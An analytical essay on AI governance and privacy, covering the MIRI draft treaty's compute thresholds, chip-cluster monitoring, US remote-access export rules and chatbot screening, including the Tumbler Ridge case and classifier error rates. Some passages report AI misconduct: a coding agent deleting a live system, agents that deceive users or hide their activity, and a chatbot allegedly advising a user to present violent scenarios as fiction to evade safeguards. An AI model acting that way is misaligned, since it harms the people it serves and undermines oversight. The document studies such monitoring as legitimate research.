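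Workload monitoring goes furthest, since it concerns what the chips are doing. Possible methods include cameras, power and network measurements, rerunning declared work, and attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded. These methods differ greatly in what they reveal. With the methods of 2025, training needs chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so an operator who connects them with slow cables can run existing models but cannot easily train new ones. This would hinder forbidden training without anyone reading the operator's data. Rerunning a chatbot's work, by contrast, would require the words its users typed. Scher and colleagues recognise that chips may hold sensitive user data, and want inspectors to see no more than they need.

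They would also allow lighter physical inspection of military and intelligence data centres. No government would sign otherwise, but foreign inspectors would then have the least access to the agencies best placed to use AI against their own citizens.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards it for as long as necessary, possibly for decades. It sets different rules for training runs of different sizes:

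- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** banned.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** allowed with approval and monitoring. The developer must submit its code and give supervised access to its data, and inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** free of any reporting or approval.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to *post-training*, which is further training of an existing model. Without it, a developer could keep improving a model trained before the treaty.

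These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the treaty would allow, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing is used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They chose cautious limits because they think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low.

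To enforce the limits, each country would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster counts if the chips are in one place, if fast links connect them, or if they work together on one task. The largest cluster that can stay outside the system is therefore 16 H100s, worth about $500,000. The time it needs to reach a threshold is

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used).

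An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, which suits fast training. Half that rate is a realistic but optimistic estimate of what it achieves in practice. At the halved rate, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

The table gives the same calculation for other sizes. Its last two columns show when Scher and colleagues expect countries to register clusters of each size, and which methods, apart from ordering owners to report, they rate as very useful to a government searching its own territory.

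| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Sales records, satellites, inspections, interviews |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, compensation for owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
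| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Compensation for owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never | None |

The cluster limit protects the upper threshold fairly well, since few people would run half a million dollars' worth of chips for two years to train a model the size of an old one. It hardly protects the lower threshold, because a small laboratory could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week without using any hardware it had to declare. Post-training is a more serious gap. Sixteen chips can perform 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so someone could download an open-weight model and retrain it past the legal limit in that time, and no chip register would reveal it.

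A lower limit would narrow these gaps. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possibility, but that would only double the times and would cover more small owners. Even the limit of 16 may be hard to enforce. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above it, but the timetable in the appendix allows until the second year for the smallest of these clusters.

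### Who is affected, and where people come under observation

Most people would notice little change. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit of 16 H100s equals about 48 to 160 home computers working together. Hobbyists could train small models without telling anyone, and chatbot users could keep using existing models.

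The direct burden would fall on chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and some universities. MIRI describes 16 H100s as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. A professor with 24 might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as many researchers already do with rented computing. She would still own the chips, but she would need permission for any training run above 10²² FLOP. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales so that nobody could assemble an undeclared cluster from individual chips.

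As the table shows, the methods become more personal as the clusters get smaller. A government can find a cluster of 100,000 chips by looking at buildings, but to find one of 16 it needs undercover officers posing as buyers, or informants among smugglers and repair shops. This is ordinary police work, and it can be targeted surveillance if officers start from evidence about particular dealers. But a regime that wants to find smaller clusters has to watch more people, even if its rules are only about chips.

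The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let people train an equally capable model with less compute. The restrictions would cover more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international technical body would classify each topic as either banned or controlled. Researchers could work on controlled topics under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. A graduate student who found a way to train models with half the compute might have to report the discovery and otherwise keep it secret. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

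Keeping AI algorithms secret by law would have an American precedent. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI algorithms would be harder to keep secret because far more people work on them and much of the knowledge is already public.

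To check that nobody was doing banned research, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on it or were working in related fields. Representatives of the researchers' home governments might attend the interviews. Officials would also track where these researchers worked, and auditors would be stationed inside high-risk organisations.

How intrusive this is depends on how many people officials watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main hardware companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. On the same assumptions as the earlier break-even calculation for 100,000 developers, watching 5,000 people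 would be justified if it cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 1 in 660 million. For 70,000 people the figure is 1 in 47 million, and for 10 million it is 1 in 330,000. Even 1 in 330,000 is a small reduction, but somebody would have to show that watching every capable programmer achieved something that watching the leading laboratories did not.

The draft is inconsistent about interview records. One article requires the technical body to protect individuals' privacy when it reports its findings, but another requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A French or Indian researcher's answers would therefore reach two foreign governments even if the report omitted them.

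Whistleblowing intrudes less on privacy because informants choose to speak and usually describe a project rather than someone's private life. The draft would void non-disclosure agreements that prevent whistleblowing, forbid retaliation against informants and their families, and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but noted that governments might see this as rewarding citizens for turning against their country.

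National intelligence agencies would do much of the remaining monitoring. The draft lists satellite, cyber and signals intelligence among the accepted means of verification, and each country would promise not to interfere with another's use of them. This promise comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It is much harder to interpret when applied to cyber operations, because a laboratory that secured its staff's email against foreign spies could be interfering with verification. The requirement to follow international law would not obviously resolve this, and it would offer little protection to researchers whose messages were intercepted.

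### The costs its authors accept

Scher and colleagues are fairly open about their treaty's drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and ending the American lead. It would also hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create some opportunities for authoritarian government. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend them only on the grounds that they are necessary.

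On authoritarianism, they share the worry that unmonitored AI could concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people at a company that built a superintelligence it could control. A treaty that prevented this would give societies time to create institutions to deal with it. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research.

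The first argument is reasonable, but it only compares the treaty with an unrestrained race, so it does not show that interviewing researchers in neighbouring fields is better than a treaty limited to data centres and the largest developers. The argument from existing surveillance is weaker because it shows only that governments can do such things, which nobody doubted.

The draft treaty concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem clearly capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, they write, governments would also have to control inference, which would require "more invasive measures". Models have become much more capable since then, so a government that adopted the treaty now would have to reconsider whether it could leave their everyday use alone.

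A false positive at this stage could also start a war, because the draft would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on a data centre, normally as a last resort, if there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence there. By comparison, a false positive in the electricity data leads only to an unnecessary inspection.

### Layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues' scheme is meant for much larger projects. A project near the bottom of its range, using two thousand H100s for three months, would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly fifteen times the amount at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether. The scheme could therefore leave almost every university alone, but it would miss many runs that MIRI considers too dangerous to allow.

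Three of the six proposed layers of evidence are technical, such as network taps and power meters, and the other three depend on people. Each layer is meant to provide meaningful evidence even if the others fail.

A rough calculation shows why several layers help. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and the failures were independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. The three technical layers alone would miss it one time in eight, so dropping the layers that watch people would make a hidden project eight times as likely to go undetected. Improving the technical layers so that each missed only a quarter of violations would make up the difference. Real failures would not be fully independent, since a government that controls a site can falsify meter readings and intimidate staff at the same time. But the example suggests that better devices could replace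 some questioning of researchers.

Baker and colleagues also warn against monitoring tools that also serve as enforcement tools. A chip that can report a violation might also accept a shutdown command, which a country could use to disable a rival's hospitals as well as its laboratories. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Following AI agents through public traces

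Registers of chips and data centres would not reveal an AI agent that misbehaves while doing permitted work. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. The chips were doing ordinary inference. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) cite this case and propose detecting loss of control from open sources (information anyone can lawfully obtain). They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and human-rights investigation, and listed 12 kinds of trace an agent might leave.

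Conversations that users publish are among the most promising traces. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has used such transcripts to document hundreds of incidents. Analysts would look for a system that deceives its user, does far more than the task requires, or uses highly sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. Other traces include exposed passwords in public code, unexpected connections to outside servers, and purchasing records that suggest an institution has given an AI more authority than it intended. Bollinger and colleagues give little weight to inhumanly fast or continuous activity, since agents can easily disguise their pace.

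Bollinger and colleagues place the greatest hopes on network traffic. The most capable agents mostly depend on models run by a few cloud companies, so an agent sends a message to one of those companies whenever it needs to reason. They call this the most reliable detection point now available, and write that monitors need no privileged access to use it. The claim about access is hard to reconcile with their description of the method as close to signals intelligence, or with their observation that the cloud companies are the ones who can see the traffic. Outsiders may be able to see some of it, but a full record of who contacts AI providers, and when, would describe the habits of millions of ordinary users and would be mass surveillance even if nobody could read the messages.

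Published transcripts raise a smaller problem. People who post a strange conversation to amuse their friends have chosen to make it public, but they may not have agreed to let an international monitoring body keep it in a database. Removing names would solve most of this problem, because the analysts are studying the AI, not the user.

Bollinger and colleagues accept that monitoring open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Agents that run entirely on their owners' machines leave few traces outside, and nobody has tested the framework on a confirmed catastrophe-scale case. The framework is probably most useful as an inexpensive check on what developers report about themselves, particularly since independent researchers have already found intrusions that a developer missed.

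### The American rule on remote access

The closest measure to chip monitoring now in force is an export control. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require a licence to supply advanced AI chips to data centres anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented the rule as closing a loophole that let companies rent chips in a third country when they could not import them.

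"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the limit applies across linked data centres that function as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work between them. Data centres that already provided this much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

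The rule has a different purpose from the MIRI draft. It is meant to preserve a national advantage, and it depends on who the customer is rather than on whether the work is dangerous. At the rate assumed for the MIRI thresholds, 758 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing for a run that the MIRI draft would ban, and the supplier would not need a licence under this provision. An American company could rent a hundred times as much.

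The licensing rule intrudes quite little on privacy. A cloud provider has to find out which company ultimately owns its customer and how much computing the customer uses, and it can do both without looking at the customer's data. No individual comes near the limit. However, a customer can easily evade the rule by hiding its ownership behind other companies, since the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Governments might respond by demanding more detailed checks on directors, investors and staff, which would be more intrusive without showing what the chips were doing.

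### The objection that compute control leads to surveillance

Some critics think that any serious attempt to control computing will end in surveillance and concentrated power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made this case in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that because a general-purpose model can be used for good or ill, nobody building one can guarantee that every use will be safe. A regulator who tried to guarantee it would have to restrict who may build or hold such models. The companies and governments that kept full access would then gain power over everyone else, and would always have a reason to watch people who wanted to catch up. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also warned against "computational control" in 2023, arguing that a worldwide system would need sweeping surveillance powers.

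Sastry and colleagues take both dangers seriously. Their main reply is that governments can exempt small-scale and non-AI computing. They also recommend privacy-preserving technology, regular reviews of which chips to control, procedural safeguards, and using such controls only for dangers that justify acting before any harm occurs. The MIRI draft shows that an exemption can be precise. Nearly everyone who owns a computer falls far below its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, so controlling compute does not have to mean watching the public.

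The exemption does much less to answer Howard's point about power. Under the MIRI draft, companies that already had powerful models could keep running them, but newcomers could not train anything comparable, so the ban would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it took effect. The technical body could also authorise larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Countries outside the council would have to accept limits they had no vote on.

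The exemption is not permanent either. In an emergency, the technical body's director could immediately lower the training thresholds or the cluster size, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it. Sastry and colleagues themselves note that any such exemption would come under pressure from progress in algorithms and hardware, and from specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute. The exemption protects the public's privacy, but it would also protect anyone who could train a model to design pathogens on a few ordinary machines.

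## Screening what people ask AI systems to do

Someone who wants help designing a pathogen does not need to own a chip or train a model. They can subscribe to a chatbot, and no register of data centres will record what they ask it. The company that runs the chatbot can see the question, and can screen it along with those of many millions of people who have no plans to hurt anyone. (It cannot see messages to an open-weight model on a home computer.)

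### From a message to a police report

Screening happens in stages, and the later stages expose more of a user's life to other people. Before any screening, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model can refuse without anyone else learning of the request, so a refusal alone is not monitoring.

Separate programs called *classifiers* then sort requests and answers into categories, such as "ordinary chemistry" and "help with a nerve agent". One classifier can check the request before the model answers, and another can check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway through. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

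Some dangers become visible only over time. A question about the dose of a sedative is unremarkable, but it is more worrying if the same person has spent a month asking how to hide the taste of drugs in wine. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns within long conversations and across several of them. This requires a provider to keep some history of each user, whereas single messages can be checked and deleted at once.

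When the software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation, what came before and after it, and any relevant earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the alert, pass it to colleagues for closer study, or decide the user has broken the rules. A ban can cover the person's other accounts. Users may appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI.

OpenAI investigates a small share of cases more deeply and notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also tell the parent about signs of acute distress, though it does not show them the conversation.

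### What the companies keep

Under their late-2025 policies, OpenAI and Anthropic erased most conversations within 30 days after a user deleted them, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. Anthropic kept conversations for up to five years if the user let it train models on them. If its classifiers flagged a conversation as breaking the rules, it could keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Records of a conversation flagged by mistake could therefore last much longer than an ordinary conversation that the user had deleted.

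Anthropic's staff could not read conversations by default, but they could read one if the user had submitted it as feedback or if enforcing the company's rules required it. OpenAI likewise limits reviewers' access and has them work in secure systems. Some business customers of both companies can arrange for the provider to keep almost none of their data, which protects confidentiality but makes it harder to find patterns that emerge over time.

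A court can override these promises. From May to September 2025, an American court made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The users were not parties to the case.

Both companies also have rules for responding to government requests for data. OpenAI's (2026) policy, in effect since January, allows disclosure in response to valid legal process, or if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic promises to challenge overly broad or vague requests, and to notify the user unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency.

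### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The user's conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. Staff reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself, DW reports. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

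O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the reviewers, based on what they could see in June, had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm critical of OpenAI, relays press reports that about a dozen employees looked at the account and that some wanted to contact the police. If that is right, the software and the reviewers worked as intended, and the failure was in the rule for what to do next.

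Seek Your Sounds notes that OpenAI told reporters it avoids over-enforcement partly because a visit from the police can be distressing. Most other people who write about shootings are working on a story or describing a nightmare, so this reason is stronger than it can sound after a massacre.

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. CP24 (2026) reported that she had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released her name. ChatGPT also allegedly helped her get around its own safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a report by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources, so this remains unproven.

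OpenAI had begun to loosen its referral criteria before the shooting. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for OpenAI to consider a risk imminent, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the software. The minister, Evan Solomon, said the company would also recheck old cases against the new standard, but OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit, according to its article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

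Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented an attack in February. The eight-month gap shows the problem with waiting for an imminent threat, since someone can be dangerous long before they set a date. But a rule that no longer requires a target, a means or a time will also catch many more people who have none of these. To judge the old threshold fairly, one would have to know how many of the similar accounts OpenAI closed that summer belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

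Bill C-34, now before Canada's Parliament, would supply part of that information. It would require chatbot companies to tell a new regulator what criteria they use for notifying the police, "if any", how often they did so, which forces they notified and in what circumstances. The required disclosures do not include how many notifications were mistaken, which would show the harm to innocent users. The bill was still in committee when Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, described testifying on it at the start of December.

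### Two influence campaigns

Monitoring does find abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two propaganda campaigns whose accounts the company had banned.

The first operation was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators ran a fake research centre, supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora, and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to help write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

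The second campaign came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write to editors and draft internal reports. They also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone seems to have read.

Account-level screening is well suited to campaigns like these. A single request to improve an article about the Middle East looks ordinary, but the same accounts made such requests repeatedly and under several false names. OpenAI (2025) had already said that its investigators study patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. The company could also act without deciding whether anybody was about to commit violence. A user banned by mistake would have lost an account, which is a real loss but much less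 serious than a police raid.

The success was partial. Articles under the Iranian identities date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign ran for over a year. Both groups used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia. The main evidence of OpenAI's success also comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders cannot check whether it closed innocent accounts. Propaganda of this sort is also far from a mass-harm event, and a state-backed team that writes thousands of messages leaves much more evidence than one person who asks a few careful questions about a virus.

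### A thousand plotters among a billion users

The main difficulty with looking for that one person is that even an accurate classifier will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are plotting mass murder. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else will flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent people.

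The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

*s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of users who are plotters, *s* is the share of plotters the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of innocent users it flags. With these figures the answer is about 1 in 1,000. The classifier is very accurate, but innocent users outnumber plotters by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

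A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose it also catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent people it screens. The third row of the table covers a case, explained below, in which the errors are not independent.

| Stage | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
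|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Second check, independent errors | 980 | about 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Second check, overlapping errors | 980 | about 59,000 | 1 in 61 |

Whether these results are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the first check only sends a conversation to a second program, a million false positives a year may do little harm. If staff spend ten minutes on each one, the work would take about 90 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that, but strangers would have read the private conversations of a million innocent people. Sending a million names to the police would be indefensible and useless, because no police force could investigate them all. Sending ten thousand names, spread over the whole world, would be easier to defend. Many people would accept ten mistaken enquiries for each mass murderer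 found, provided the enquiries were discreet and left no lasting record.

The figures so far are per person, but classifiers usually judge messages or conversations. If a user sends 1,000 messages a year and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the user has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that year (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In practice, false alarms would mostly affect toxicologists, crime writers, security researchers and people with violent intrusive thoughts, and most users would never trigger one.

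### Why a second check disappoints

That concentration is also why errors are rarely independent. The second check usually examines the same text as the first. If the first classifier flagged a novelist because her chapter resembles a plan for a school shooting, the second will probably flag her for the same reason.

The third row of the table assumes that a tenth of the million innocent people flagged have written something that really does look like a plot. The second check wrongly confirms half of this group and 1 per cent of the others. That leaves 50,000 + 9,000 = 59,000 innocent people, nearly six times as many as before. Misses can overlap too. A plotter who disguises his questions as fiction may get past both checks for the same reason, in which case the figure of 980 is too high.

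Human reviewers do not entirely solve this. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse. A human reviewer also looked at it but did not know it was for a doctor, and Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police cleared him, but only after obtaining his searches, location history, messages and photographs from Google. Google still refused to restore the account.

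The police got the right answer because they had different evidence. In screening generally, the best way to make a second check independent is to look at something other than the conversation, such as purchases, movements or other people's accounts of the user. A more accurate system may therefore have to collect more information about the people it wrongly flags. That is a reason to keep the first list short and to require a court's approval before anyone looks for the extra evidence.

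### Published error rates

The best public figures come from Anthropic's work on classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent and raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. A successor system, published in January 2026, checks all traffic with a method that needs little compute, checks suspicious exchanges with one that needs more, and refuses about 0.05 per cent of real traffic. Most of those refusals are presumably false positives, since almost all of the traffic is harmless.

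A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is impressive, but it would still affect many people on a large service. OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and at that volume the same rate would produce 1.25 million refusals a day. Those refusals would be a nuisance, but nobody should treat the people who receive them as suspects on that basis alone.

The figures for misses are harder to interpret because the test attacks were written by machines, and real plotters may write cleverer attacks or much less clever ones. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of the test, but a real plotter might need only one answer.

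None of this measures how well a company can tell that a person is dangerous. Deciding whether an answer contains a recipe for a nerve agent is much easier than deciding whether someone who writes about guns will use one. OpenAI's description of its screening for violence gives no error rates. OpenAI does publish yearly reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires companies to include indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. But a count of overturned bans would miss anyone wrongly banned who did not appeal, as well as plotters whom nobody noticed.

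### Checking who is asking

Companies can avoid some of these errors by finding out who the user is before giving sensitive help. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. It also set up a special access programme that gave vetted life-science institutions a less restricted model. In February 2026 it added Trusted Access for Cyber, through which security professionals who prove their identity can get fuller help with work that resembles hacking. Anthropic, which has used weapons classifiers since May 2025, can likewise exempt vetted customers whose legitimate research would trigger them.

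Identity checks reduce the number of people who need to be screened, which makes each flag more likely to be correct. Suppose that only a million of the billion users want detailed help with virology, and that the service gives it only to those who identify themselves. If all 1,000 plotters have to join that million, the first classifier flags 990 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, so about half of those flagged are plotters. This is too optimistic, because virologists routinely ask questions that look alarming. If the classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, it flags about 50,000 innocent people, and the chance that a flagged person is a plotter falls to about 1 in 51. That is still twenty times higher than when everybody is screened, and the other 999 million users do not have to identify themselves.

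Identity checks burden the people who go through them. The provider holds a record of which named scientist asked what about which pathogen, and that record would interest a foreign intelligence service as much as a safety team. An amateur or a researcher at a little-known university may fail the check because they lack an employer the company recognises. A passport scan also doesn't show whether the person using an account is the one who opened it. Attackers who reached commercial models through illegal resellers this autumn would have passed any check that the reseller had passed.

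### Clio: studying use without studying users

A company that wants to know how people misuse its model in general does not have to read their conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such systems, describes the main stages:

1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, usually what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
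2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. A language model writes a description of each cluster, and the system discards clusters with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users.
4. Another model audits each description for privacy on a scale from 1, which means that it contains direct identifiers such as names, to 5, which means that it contains only general details.

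An analyst sees a line such as "users ask for help writing fake product reviews" and roughly how common such requests are. This can reveal abuse that nobody had thought to look for. In 2024 Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. It also showed that the company's ordinary classifiers had wrongly flagged job-seekers who pasted in their own CVs and *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing combat statistics.

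Clio's protections, like repeated screening, are weaker if their failures are correlated. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could then survive several stages, and language models do the work at most of those stages. It also warns of harm to groups. For example, a cluster showing that members of a small religious community often ask about leaving it could cause trouble for all of them without naming anyone. An attacker might also get around the minimum cluster size by opening many accounts and writing conversations that resemble a target's, so that a cluster containing one real person looks large enough to keep. Anthropic audits the system regularly and plans to move it to newer models as they appear.

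Clio cannot stop a particular person, because its protections remove the information that would identify them. In the earlier example, if plotters chat about as much as other people do, a sample of a million conversations would contain roughly one from a plotter. The system would either discard that conversation with other small clusters or, if it resembled the rest, include it in a cluster described as ordinary chemistry questions. To act on what a cluster shows, as with the spam network, the company has to go back to accounts and conversations it has kept. Clio can show a company what to look for and how often its classifiers err, and it reduces the need for staff to browse conversations, but someone still has to do the screening.

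### When company screening becomes state surveillance

A company that reads a user's conversation can refuse to answer or close the account, whereas a government that reads the same conversation can search the user's home or imprison them. For that reason, many constitutional rights restrict only the state. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that section 8 of the Canadian Charter protects people's reasonable expectations of privacy from intrusion "by the state". On the face of it, OpenAI's scanning of its own servers is not a search by the state.

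Governments can demand data from AI companies, and they do so more and more often. The table combines OpenAI's figures for late 2024 and late 2025 with the latest figures from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For account data, not conversations | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| For the content of conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
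| In emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The total rose elevenfold in eighteen months but is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and this surveillance is mostly targeted. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, covering 84 accounts, and to only one of the ten emergency requests.

In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports of suspected child abuse to the police. This was about 160 times the number of government requests. American law requires providers to report such material when they find it, but not to search for it. The reports show how a company that screens all its users can give the police large numbers of leads about people whom no one in government had suspected.

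American judges have had to decide where the company's search ends and the government's begins. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court treated NCMEC as a government body and held that its analyst searched an email by opening it after AOL's software had flagged it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to look at images that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed. The police may generally repeat a search that a private party has already made so, oddly, the more of a user's messages a company's staff read, the less the police may need a warrant.

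Governments can also change what companies report without demanding any particular person's data. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting, and two days later the company promised to set up a direct line to the police and do more work on its referral criteria. Parliament had not voted on any of this. The ministers had good reasons, but a government could use the same method to seek reports about protesters.

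Bill C-34 would make some of this law. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* points out that the bill would make companies publish their policies and statistics on police referrals, but would not require them to report anyone. It would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that such a service might include the police. That reading seems strained, since the bill has the chatbot direct the user to the service, not send the conversation there. But a chatbot cannot interrupt at the right moment unless software is reading everything, so the bill would in effect make screening a legal duty instead of a company's choice.

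The new regulator could also issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, and penalties under the bill could reach 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Even if the guidance were not binding, a company facing fines of that size would probably follow it and report doubtful cases to be safe. The company would suffer if it failed to report a killer, but if it wrongly reported a user, the harm would fall on that user, whom the public would never hear about.

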